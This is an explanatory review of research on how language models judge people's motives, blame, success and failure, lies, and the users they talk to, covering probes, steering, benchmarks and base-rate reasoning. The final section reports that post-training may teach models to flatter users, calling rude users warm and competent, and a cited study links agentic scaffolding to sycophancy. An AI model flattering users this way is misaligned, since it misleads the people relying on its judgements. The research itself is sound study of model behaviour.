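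The evidence is better for concern for others. When Dr Bauer told the compliance department and the story stated that he wanted to protect patients, the probe read 0.67, compared with 0.05 in the original. The rating was already 0.79 in the original, which didn't mention protecting anyone. But even this probe has problems. It read only 0.23 when the story said Dr Bauer wanted to protect patients but had him stay silent, though that is a strange story. In the version with the authorities, adding the same sentence stopped the model from answering with a number.

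### Changing the representation

Wu and Shi also tested whether changing the model's activations would bring its ratings closer to people's. To raise intent to harm, they averaged the activations for texts that state it, subtracted the average for texts that state duty, and added a fraction of the difference just before the model answered. They raised self-interest in the same way, and lowered duty and concern for others.

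Adding 88% of the difference for intent to harm raised its rating to the human average, and adding 92% did the same for self-interest. For concern for others, a shift of only 27% in the opposite direction was enough. The rating for duty hardly changed until the shift reached 80%, then fell steeply and matched the human average at about 90%. At that point, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points too low.

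Each of these shifts affected more than one motive. The shift for intent to harm also brought self-interest almost exactly to the human level, and it raised concern for others, which was already too high. The directions may therefore capture something broader than a single motive. In their steering experiments on blame, Yu and colleagues removed from each direction whatever it shared with the others they were testing, but Wu and Shi didn't do this in their main steering runs.

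Steering the model moderately along the probe's own direction barely changed its rating for intent to harm, and steering it very strongly stopped it from giving a number. The low probe readings for malice therefore don't by themselves explain the low ratings. Steering with activity associated with malicious texts supports that explanation better, because it does raise the ratings.

### Motives in the model's own words

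People answering a questionnaire have to consider malice even if they would never have thought of it themselves. The psychologists who devised the Dr Bauer story had also asked 201 people to explain a similar case in their own words. In it, an insurance employee named Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers, and either stays silent or reports them through one of the same three channels. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified the motives in both sets of answers, without labels showing which were human.

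A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared as a motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, and in 0% to 1% of Gemma's answers. Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93% when Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, but was only 0% to 7% when they added an equally long sentence about him moving an armchair.

Some of the gap between Gemma and people may come from the format. People could write as much as they liked, while Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each of Gemma's completions. When Stephan told the authorities, people named an average of 1.63 of the four motives per answer and Gemma named 0.58. When he told the compliance department, both averaged about 1.7, but Gemma still never mentioned malice, while 11.8% of people did.

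The free answers also show why reporting didn't raise people's ratings of concern for others. When Stephan stayed silent, 53% of people's answers mentioned concern for others as a motive, slightly more than when he told the compliance department (49%). Gemma mentioned it in 13% of its answers when he stayed silent and 87% when he reported internally. People apparently attributed silence to a wish to protect someone far more often than Gemma did.

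Gemma's explanations also seem easily swayed by other details. Adding the irrelevant armchair to the story raised the share of answers naming duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan told the compliance department. When he had a grudge, the model named malice in 69% of its answers even if he kept quiet, though silence protects the colleagues he resents. He could be saving the information for later, but the model may also have been repeating the most striking fact in the story. People never saw the version with a grudge, so we don't know whether they would have reacted as strongly.

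If other models behave similarly, an employer who asks a model to assess a complaint could get very different answers depending on who describes the case. A neutral summary would make the person who complained look public-spirited, but the same complaint could look like revenge if the accused colleague mentioned an old quarrel.

### Newer models and other kinds of case

Wu and Shi also gave the questionnaire to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. When Dr Bauer made a report, all four models judged him more charitably than people did in three respects. They rated him 0.59 to 1.59 points higher for concern for others, 0.10 to 1.46 points lower for self-interest and 0.08 to 1.71 points lower for intent to harm. Their ratings for duty were within 0.4 points of people's ratings when he told the compliance department or the authorities, but 0.47 to 1.21 points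 higher when he went to the press.

So the charitable ratings aren't limited to small or old models. Wu and Shi couldn't examine the Claude models' activations, so it's unknown whether the ratings have the same cause in those models. An Anthropic research programme supported Wu, but the company had no role in the study.

Gemma was less charitable when Dr Bauer stayed silent, giving lower ratings than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. Models can also be harsher than people when a story describes somebody as callous. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested models on 80 stories similar to Joshua Knobe's story about the chairman and the environment. In one of them, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models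 rated how intentionally he caused the deaths, from 0 to 10.

Post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated harmful side effects as more intentional than people did. The models' average ratings ranged from 8.06 to 9.92, while 22 people who rated 20 of these stories in an earlier study gave an average of 7.62. The models also rated helpful side effects as more intentional (6.09 to 6.55, against 4.47). Intending an outcome isn't the same as having a malicious motive, and these stories state that the person knew about the harm and didn't care. But the results are consistent with what happened when Stephan had a grudge. A model that rarely infers bad motives from an ambiguous act may still judge someone severely when the text gives it a reason to.

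Raimondi and colleagues also tested the same models before post-training and found almost no difference between harmful and helpful side effects (0.06 to 0.51 points, compared with 1.60 to 3.83 afterwards). They conclude that post-training introduces or amplifies the bias. But the early differences could be small because the models can't use a rating scale properly before post-training. Wu and Shi had this problem with Gemma 4. Before post-training, its ratings for opposite motives on the everyday texts were only about half a point apart, compared with more than two points afterwards, so Wu and Shi couldn't tell whether post-training had made the model more charitable.

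### Whether the charitable reading is wrong

Dr Bauer is fictional, and the story doesn't give his motive. A model that sees less malice in him than people do isn't necessarily wrong, since people may be too suspicious. Some evidence about real whistleblowers favours the charitable view. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of surveys of more than 42,000 US government employees, which found that moral concerns mattered more to whether people reported wrongdoing than their feelings about their employer, fear of reprisal, or satisfaction with recognition and rewards. However, surveys are poor at detecting spite, because few people would admit to it and some might not recognise it in themselves.

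The models' instructions complicate this defence. Wu and Shi told their models to answer as a particular member of the German public would, and Wu and Dreher used nearly the same wording. Read literally, this means the models' task was to predict how that person would rate Dr Bauer, and such a prediction can be wrong. Wrong predictions would mislead researchers who use models in place of survey participants about what the public thinks, even if the public is mistaken about whistleblowers. Models made a similar error with gambles, when they predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do.

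It isn't clear how closely the models followed the instruction. In Wu and Dreher's study, simulated respondents 16 years apart in age gave ratings that differed by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. The ratings may therefore be closer to the model's default judgement than to a prediction about a particular person. Asking the same models directly what Dr Bauer wanted would help to distinguish the two, but neither study did so.

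Real cases could provide a better test if investigators had found messages or witnesses that revealed the whistleblower's motive. Knowing whether the accusation was true wouldn't reveal the motive, since somebody can report a real fraud purely out of spite.

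## Explaining success, failure and blame by character or circumstance

If Dana misses a deadline, her manager may conclude that she is careless, or that nobody could have done the job in the time. Lee Ross thought people rely too much on character when they explain what others do. The whistleblower studies compared motives with each other, not character with circumstances, so they don't show whether language models do the same.

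### One act from two points of view

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including the fundamental attribution error. They used 200 invented management scenarios, with five tests of each bias per scenario. The attribution test has two versions, one in which the model has done something controversial and one in which it has watched somebody else do it. Both versions offer the same explanations, some based on character and some on circumstances, and the model answers on a seven-point scale.

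Scores run from −1 to 1, and random answers average 0. A model gets the highest score if it explains its own act by the situation and the other person's by character. GPT-4o scored 0.18. For comparison, answers of 5 and 4 would score 0.20 under the usual formula, which divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one. Averaged over all the models, this bias ranked only 18th of the 30 biases.

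Those models are now old, and the test measures a double standard, which psychologists call the actor–observer asymmetry, rather than the error Ross described. A model that attributed everyone's behaviour to character, including its own, would make Ross's error constantly and still score 0. To measure that error, researchers would have to vary the pressure on somebody, as Jones and Harris did with their Castro essays, and check whether the model's explanation changes as much as it should.

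GPT-4o's answers changed much more with the outcome in another of Malberg and colleagues' tests, in which the model is told that it succeeded or failed at a task and rates how far its own qualities explain the result. It scored 0.59 for self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), members of a pair rated their own part in good and bad outcomes, and Llama-3.3-70B agents with assigned personas showed less of this bias than people did. But the agents also used a narrower range of the scale, which would shrink the gap between their ratings for good and bad outcomes even if they were as biased as people.

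### Later tests

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, but used the failures of AI agents instead of human behaviour. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of tasks that failed for unclear reasons, such as a program timing out when the cause could have been a slow server or bad code. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

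The table shows how often the model's answer changed with its role. "Expected" means that the model blamed circumstances when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the auditor. "Reverse" means the opposite.

| Model | Agent working for a human: expected | Agent working for a human: reverse | Two agents: expected | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
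| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |

The reverse cases roughly indicate how often a model changes its answer for no systematic reason. With 100 records of each kind, GPT-5.1's gap of five cases to one could easily be chance, but most of the other gaps are too large for that. Part of the asymmetry may just be the models following the prompt, since telling a model that it is an auditor implies that it should find fault.

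All six models also blamed the agent from both points of view more often when it worked for a human than when it worked with another agent. GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of records with a human and 42% of records with two agents. The models may all be reluctant to blame a human user, or GPT-5.1 may have written the records with a human in a way that makes the agent look guiltier.

In a second experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues used failures with a known cause. An agent answered financial questions from documents that sometimes lacked the necessary evidence, and a model had to judge whether the evidence was missing, the reasoning was faulty or the answer was right. QwQ-32B was correct 53% of the time. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained to argue against its first reaction before deciding, was correct 71% of the time and showed the expected asymmetry in 5% of cases.

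Models can also give too little weight to what a person is trying to do. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) describes a tweet that offers a link to anyone whose horses need shelter from a fire. Llama 3, reasoning step by step, classed it as a request for help. When prompted to consider the user's goal first, it correctly classed the tweet as an offer. Salemi and colleagues also asked Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma which kind of cause matters more for detecting intent, and all three underrated personal causes. That question is about how to do a task, though, so a model could answer it badly and still explain people's behaviour well.

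### The same result under different names

Researchers can show that a model treats people unequally by changing the person and keeping everything else the same, even without knowing the right explanation. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) did this with 400 templates about successes and failures in ten areas of life, such as education, healthcare and sport. In one pair, Amina either gets the top score in her programming class or fails it. The researchers changed the names to suggest different sexes, races, religions and nationalities, which produced about 140,000 prompts.

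For each success, the model chooses between high effort, high ability, an easy task and good luck. For each failure, the options are low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. Raj and colleagues combined the probabilities of the four answers into one number:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model explains Amina's success with probabilities of 0.40 for effort, 0.30 for ability, 0.20 for an easy task and 0.10 for luck, d is 0.40. If d drops to 0.10 when only the name changes, the model is giving the second person less credit for the same result. For a failure, a higher d means the model places more blame on the person.

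Of the three models, Aya-Expanse-8B mostly explained both successes and failures by luck and task difficulty, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. The models gave personal causes more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and gave mostly external causes for White and Black men. They often blamed failures on the person when the name was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean.

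Raj and colleagues conclude that models favour dominant groups and give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. Their results only partly fit this conclusion. French and German people are not obviously marginalised, and the models' similar explanations for White and Black men don't fit the claim either. The significance tests for people judged alone compare each group's d with zero, so they can show that a model prefers personal explanations for a group, but not that it treats two groups differently.

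In another version, two people get the same result, and the measure is how much d changes for one of them:

Δd = d when judged alone − d when judged as part of a pair

All three models blamed people more for failure when somebody else had failed too. For success, Aya and Llama gave people in pairs more personal credit, and only Qwen gave them less, especially if they were East Asian. The paper still summarises this as a general loss of credit for success.

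Raj and colleagues also added a named observer who offers an explanation of the result. The observer's identity affected the model's answer beyond the effect of the explanation. In one analysis, the larger models were more sensitive to identity, but in another, Aya, the smallest model, was the most sensitive in cases of success.

Adding effort and ability together also hides a familiar stereotype. If a model attributed a woman's win to hard work and a man's to talent, both would have the same d. The distinction matters for failure too, because people can usually choose to try harder but not to be more able. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two might reveal biases their measure misses.

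### Three people and one air strike

A person who hurts somebody may have acted deliberately but under orders, or freely but in ignorance, so deciding between character and circumstances isn't enough. The benchmark from Yu and colleagues covers such cases and asks separately how responsible a person is for a bad outcome and how much blame they deserve. Someone can be responsible and still have an excuse that reduces the blame.

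One case is the air strike in which the platoon leader, unlike the general, knows that workers are cleaning the building he picks. The soldier who receives his order knows too, and the strike injures the workers. Yu and colleagues print the story without the verdicts of the two experts who labelled it. Applying their five dimensions gives roughly this picture:

| Dimension | Question | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
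|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the person perform the act deliberately? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness | Did they act without orders, threats or strong pressure? | Yes | Only in choosing the building | No |
| Foreknowledge | Did they know what could happen, or should they have known? | No, unless he ought to have checked | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability | Did they have the practical means to prevent it? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
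| Obligation | Did their role or situation give them a duty to prevent it? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Intention here refers to the act, not its result. All three meant to take part in a strike, but they may not have wanted to injure anyone. Controllability doesn't depend on what a person knew. The general could have chosen the other building, so he counts as able to prevent the injuries.

The platoon leader clearly deserves the most blame, but ranking the soldier and the general is harder. An observer who cares most about what people knew will blame the soldier more, while one who cares most about freedom of choice may blame the general more.

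### How closely models match the experts

Always giving the benchmark's most common answer would match the experts on about 41% of responsibility questions and 31% of blame questions. Grok-4.3, the best of the 32 models overall, matched them on 56% of responsibility questions and 60% of blame questions. The 23 open models averaged 39% and 35%, so many did little better than a constant answer, or did worse. Several of the commercial models were cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models might score higher.

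Larger models did better. Among the open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, the logarithm of size accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models also did better than older ones of similar size. Accuracy on responsibility rose from 38% for Qwen2-7B to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 38%.

Prompting made less difference. Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%, and telling the models to consider the five dimensions raised it to 41.9%. Even knowing the correct values of the dimensions isn't enough to determine the answer. When Yu and colleagues applied a simple hand-written rule to those values, it matched the experts on 34% of responsibility questions and 47% of blame questions.

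Models had particular trouble with chains of command like the one in the air strike. Grok-4.3's rankings of people by responsibility had an average correlation of 0.67 with the experts' rankings in ordinary situations, but only 0.32 when one person gave orders to another. GPT-5-mini's correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.30.

GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.3 were also less accurate at judging responsibility when the person had acted under orders or pressure. GPT-5-mini matched the experts' responsibility labels 59% of the time in these cases, compared with 70% when the person had acted freely. For Grok-4.3 the figures were 57% and 67%. We would expect this if models gave too little weight to circumstances, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether their wrong answers were too harsh or too lenient. The two sets of questions also involve different kinds of story, and for blame the gap was under 3 points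 in Grok-4.3 and very slightly reversed in GPT-5-mini.

These scores exclude questions on which the two experts disagreed: 11% of those about invented scenarios and 17% of those based on real disputes from Reddit. The Reddit disputes are closer to what people ask chatbots about.

### Having the right information and judging badly

Yu and colleagues ran steering tests on five small models. Foreknowledge, which separates the general from the platoon leader, gave less consistent results than intention and obligation. Steering along the foreknowledge direction shifted both responsibility and blame as expected in the two Llama models, but only responsibility in the two Qwen models. Steering along the voluntariness direction had the expected effect in all five models, though only at some layers.

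Before they started to reason, the models had apparently already inferred much from the story about who acted deliberately and who had a duty. The probes' average accuracy was 73.8% at the end of the prompt, slightly higher than the 71.1% just before the model gave its verdict.

But a model can represent relevant facts about a person, respond to them in the right direction, and still reach the wrong verdict. Llama-3.2-1B passed the steering tests for intention and obligation, yet it matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions and 16% of blame questions. Random guessing would match 25%.

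## Judging whether someone is lying

Someone who takes a black sweet usually isn't trying to hide which sweets she likes, so her choice is good evidence of her tastes. But suppose Dana tells her manager that she missed her deadline because she was ill. If she is lying, she has chosen her words to mislead.

Bayes' rule shows why lies are hard to detect. A statement is good evidence of lying only if liars are much more likely to make it than honest people are, and a competent liar says what an honest person would say. Suppose 90% of people who miss a deadline through illness say so, and 80% of people who simply forgot also claim to have been ill. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that Dana forgot should lower it only to 9% after she says she was ill. Liars can also adapt, so if an employer's chatbot rates detailed excuses as more credible, dishonest employees will add details.

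A false statement isn't necessarily a lie. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the speaker deliberately tries to convince someone of something the speaker knows is false. If Dana wrote down the wrong date and tells her manager that the deadline is tomorrow, she is wrong but not lying. Calling her a liar requires inferring what she believed and what she wanted her manager to believe.

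### The human benchmark and truth bias

People are bad at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual figure of about 54% correct, from a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, where guessing would give 50%. Professionals who judge credibility also do poorly.

People also tend to judge statements true whether or not they are. Researchers call this truth bias and measure it as the percentage of statements that someone judges true. In a test where half the statements are lies, anything above 50% shows a bias towards belief. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found a truth bias of 59% to 64% in people and 67% to 99% in early chatbots such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbots stayed strongly truth-biased even when the prompt encouraged suspicion or gave the real share of lies.

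Some truth bias is reasonable outside the laboratory. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe others by default because most of what others tell them is honest. But the bias makes overall accuracy hard to interpret. On a test with equal numbers of truths and lies, a judge who believes everything gets every truth right and every lie wrong, scoring 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin would on average. Measuring accuracy separately for truths and lies distinguishes the two.

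### Twenty-five years of trained classifiers

Researchers were training programs to detect lies in text long before ChatGPT. A typical program converts each statement into numbers, such as word frequencies, and learns from labelled examples which patterns go with lying. Loconte, Festor and colleagues reviewed 289 reports on such programs and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers. The pooled accuracy for data that are half true and half false was 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Methods that have trained people score statements by hand reach about 70%.

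Large language models haven't raised this figure so far. Only 12 of the reports in the pooled analysis tested them, and these models scored 1.2 percentage points below simple statistical classifiers. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually train for the task, scored 3.5 points above the simple classifiers. Most of the large models were prompted without being trained for the task, so the comparison partly measures the effect of training. It is also weak evidence about current systems, because the literature search ended in March 2025 and the examples of large models that Loconte and colleagues give are FLAN-T5, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

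The 74.4% figure is probably an overestimate too. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that researchers could verify, such as descriptions of a video they had shown the speaker. In a further 38%, researchers told people to lie or be truthful and trusted them to comply. Classifiers scored 5.7 points higher on such data than on verifiable data. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

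The most reused data combine genuine hotel reviews from travel websites with fake ones that researchers paid online workers to write, so a classifier can score well by learning to tell guests from online workers rather than truth from lies. Miah and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these reviews, and it reached 92%. It reached 73% when they trained it on smartphone reviews whose truthful and deceptive writers were all phone owners recruited through the same platform.

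### Asking a language model

Someone who asks a chatbot whether Dana is lying usually has no labelled examples to train it on. Miah and colleagues tested this situation using the hotel reviews, 320 recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and 121 clips from real trials. Given only the text, GPT-4o judged 59% of the reviews, 52% of the descriptions and 68% of the trial clips correctly. With up to ten labelled examples similar to the statement being judged, its best results were 74.5%, 56% and 80%, respectively.

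I don't put much weight on the trial results. The dataset mostly treats a guilty verdict as proof that the defendant's statements were lies, but guilty people say many true things and juries make mistakes. The trials were also public, so a model may have read about them during training.

The paper reports overall accuracy and an F1 score, which drops when a model favours one answer, but it doesn't report accuracy separately for truths and lies. We can still work out roughly how lopsided the answers were, because each dataset contains about equal numbers of both. For the descriptions of people, GPT-4o's accuracy of 52% and F1 of 44% imply that it judged about 91% of either the truths or the lies correctly and 14% of the other, but we can't tell which it favoured. For the trial clips, accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies must have been nearly equal.

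The models' explanations suggest some causes of their errors. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of the descriptions and judged all 16 to be lies, but 11 were true. Honest people are often vague when they chat about someone they know. A model also treated superlatives as a sign of deception when a speaker called her best friend the sweetest person she had ever met. Detail was a better guide in a sample of 86 hotel reviews. Llama judged 67 fake because they lacked detail, and it was right about 54. It accepted the other 19 as suitably detailed, but 7 of those were fake.

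More reasoning or more evidence didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were 66% and 68% accurate on the trial clips when they gave a verdict first and explained it afterwards, but only 58% and 59% accurate when they reasoned before answering. Models given the video recordings missed much of what the speakers did. One described a woman as making minimal hand gestures in a clip where human annotators had recorded complex hand movements.

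### Seven theories of lying

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested somewhat newer models and do report results for truths and lies separately. They gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements came from the three sources that Miah and colleagues used and from two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game.

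Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received passages from the literature on that theory. The passages barely changed accuracy, which was 54.6% without them and 54.5% with them. Without them, the models correctly judged 62% of truths and 44% of lies.

Even 54.6% flatters the models. Of the 700 statements, 416 were true, so answering "truthful" every time would have scored 59.4%, more than the models managed with any of the theories. Averaging the accuracies for truths and lies removes this advantage:

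| Theory in the prompt | Main idea | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are more detailed and less tidy | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that somebody could check | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | Liars' emotions show despite their efforts | 58% | 47% | 52% |
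| Four-factor theory | Lying causes arousal, emotion, mental effort and attempts at control | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars omit, distort or evade | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars adapt to the listener | 58% | 40% | 49% |

The theories mainly changed how readily the models accused people of lying. The models judged 88% of statements true with truth-default theory, compared with 32% with the verifiability approach. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives a model a rule for judging a statement that itself offers little evidence. Truth-default theory, which is Levine's own, came second by their measure with 57.9%, but the average in the table shows that models using it could barely tell truths from lies.

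The two theories at the top do seem to have helped, though perhaps only with some kinds of statement. Given the summary of details and complications, and no extra passages, the models correctly judged 71% of the hotel reviews but only 52% of the statements about friends. Guests wrote the genuine hotel reviews, and paid workers wrote the fake ones.

### What makes a model suspicious

How readily the models believe a statement depends heavily on the setting. With the summary of four-factor theory, they accepted 93% of the genuine hotel reviews and caught 28% of the fakes. In the first set of cheating interviews, they accepted only 35% of the honest denials and caught 61% of the false ones. The models evidently treat a student answering an interviewer's questions about cheating as more suspect than a guest praising a hotel, even though most of the students were telling the truth.

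Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found a similar change in an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, across 12 studies. It leaned towards judging people honest when they talked about their friends and towards judging them dishonest when it watched interrogations about cheating. In one study, according to MSUToday (2025), it judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths. Telling it to answer as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

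Models trained to reason seem less inclined to believe what people say, but not consistently. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models judged 59.3% of statements true on average, against 71.0% for other models, though the gap varied between models. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 were good at recognizing truths but poor at recognizing lies.

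In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model and the most inclined to judge statements true. Because most of the statements were true, this tendency may explain some of its accuracy. Nobody seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 that separate truths from lies, so it's unclear whether they do better.

### Liars who plan ahead

A student denying that she cheated tells one lie to one interviewer, whereas in the party game Mafia, two players secretly work together to deceive a whole group. Each night they choose another player to kill, and each day everybody discusses who the culprits are and votes somebody out.

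In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 28 games between people and name the two mafia members. The transcripts did not reveal the roles of players who had been voted out. Across transcripts that ended on different days, the model named at least one mafia member in 58.6% of cases, compared with 40.3% for random guesses. It named both in 12.6% of cases, compared with 2.6% for random guesses.

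These averages count the same game several times, and the model's success depends heavily on the day. After the first day, it named at least one mafia member in 13 of 28 games (46%), which is close to chance. After the third, it did so in 17 of 23 (74%). But Kao and colleagues underestimate chance at that point, because their random guesser can pick players the mafia have already killed. Ruling out two victims would raise the guesser's success rate to about 50%.

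So the model probably detected something, but not necessarily lies. Its explanations often mention who had received votes, so it could have been relying on the other players' suspicions. Kao and colleagues also count everything the mafia say as deceptive, although mafia members can say many true things.

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) uses a more precise test, which labels 2,360 individual statements from a related game, One Night Ultimate Werewolf, by what each speaker knew at the time. The speaker's knowledge matters because a player's role can change without the player knowing, so a false claim can be sincere. On an earlier version of the benchmark, leading models that could use both the video and the text showed "substantial limitations".

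### One accusation in four

Laboratory tests usually contain far more lies than an ordinary workplace does. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, through a classifier that judges 74.4% of both truths and lies correctly. The classifier flags about 74 of the lies, but it also flags 25.6% of the 900 true statements, or about 230. About one in four of the roughly 305 flagged statements is a lie.

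This calculation uses Bayes' rule again, with the base rate (the share of statements that are lies) as the prior. The table repeats it for other base rates and for the models that Markowitz and Levine tested without extra passages. Those models flagged 43.8% of lies and 37.9% of truths.

| Share of statements that are lies | Correct accusations, 74.4% classifier | Correct accusations, prompted models |
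|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 24% | 11% |
| 1% | 3% | 1% |

If 10% of statements are lies, a statement that the prompted models label a lie still has only an 11% chance of being one. That increase is too small to justify questioning Dana, let alone disciplining her. For the better classifier to be right about half of the statements it labels as lies, it would have to label about 92% of honest statements as honest while still detecting 74% of lies.

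A flag from the better classifier could still help someone who can check the facts. Checking the 305 flagged statements would find 74 of the 100 lies, whereas checking 305 at random would find about 30. Only about 4% of the unflagged statements would be lies. But these figures hold only if the classifier works as well on the employer's statements as it did in the laboratory, and accuracy usually drops on new kinds of data.

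### How people treat a confident accusation

People don't always accept a lie detector's verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people ten statements each about events such as operations, car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). The verdicts were right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

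Participants' verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it judged a statement to be a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it judged a statement true. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further participants' verdicts were from its own. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and hesitate to call somebody a liar without a good reason.

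However, the pattern can be explained without any special dislike of confident machines. Suppose participants privately rate the average statement at 14, or mildly believable, and settle halfway between that and the AI's verdict. An average accusation, at −25, would move by 19.5 points and an average verdict of "true", at 25, by 5.5. These are almost exactly the observed figures. A very confident accusation would move furthest because it starts furthest from what people already think.

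Participants would have done better by following the more accurate AI. Its verdicts alone had a 90% chance of ranking a random true statement as more believable than a random lie, compared with 76% for participants who saw those verdicts. Participants with the less accurate AI scored 57%, which was not significantly better than that AI's own 54%.

People may trust an algorithm's verdict more when they ask for it. In a 2024 experiment described by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, participants who chose to see an algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than participants who were shown them automatically. A manager who asks a chatbot whether Dana's excuse is a lie has also chosen to see a prediction.

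## What chatbots infer about the people who use them

When Dana's manager asks a chatbot whether her excuse is a lie, he also gives it evidence about himself, including his wording, spelling and tone, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. The chatbot's inferences about him from this evidence are its user model. He didn't ask for these inferences and usually can't see them, but they can affect the answer he gets.

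### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe first impressions in terms of warmth (how good somebody's intentions seem) and competence (how capable they seem of acting on them). Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked for both kinds of impression in three open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Deas and McKeown needed messages meant to give a known impression of the user, so they had each model write messages to a chatbot from users described as, for example, "friendly and meticulous". The descriptions used 131 words for high or low warmth and 104 for high or low competence, singly and in pairs of one word from each set, in both orders. Each model wrote ten messages per description, for a total of 10 × (2 × 131 × 104 + 131 + 104) = 274,830. For a caring but unintelligent user, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a request for help that begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors".

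They then asked each model for its impression of the writer. In one version, the message opened the conversation and the user's next turn asked for the model's impression "of me". In the other, the model judged the author of a quoted text. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the intended trait. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Warmth, "me" | Warmth, author of a text | Competence, "me" | Competence, author of a text |
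|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 81% | 52% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48% | 74% | 57% | 61% |

The models did badly on "me" because they tended to call the user warm and competent whatever the message. Versions without post-training were also inaccurate, but not all of them leaned towards praise, so post-training may have taught the models to flatter.

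Linear probes on the models' activations were much more accurate than the models' own answers, at 80% to 90% for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. A chatbot that tells a rude user he seems warm may therefore still represent him as cold. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they learned from many thousands of labelled messages and the models answered without seeing any.

"Cold" here also means only that a message resembles what the model writes when told to imitate a cold person. Four language researchers who compared pairs of messages mostly agreed with the intended traits, so the models' associations are similar to people's. The study didn't test whether real users who write this way are cold or incompetent.

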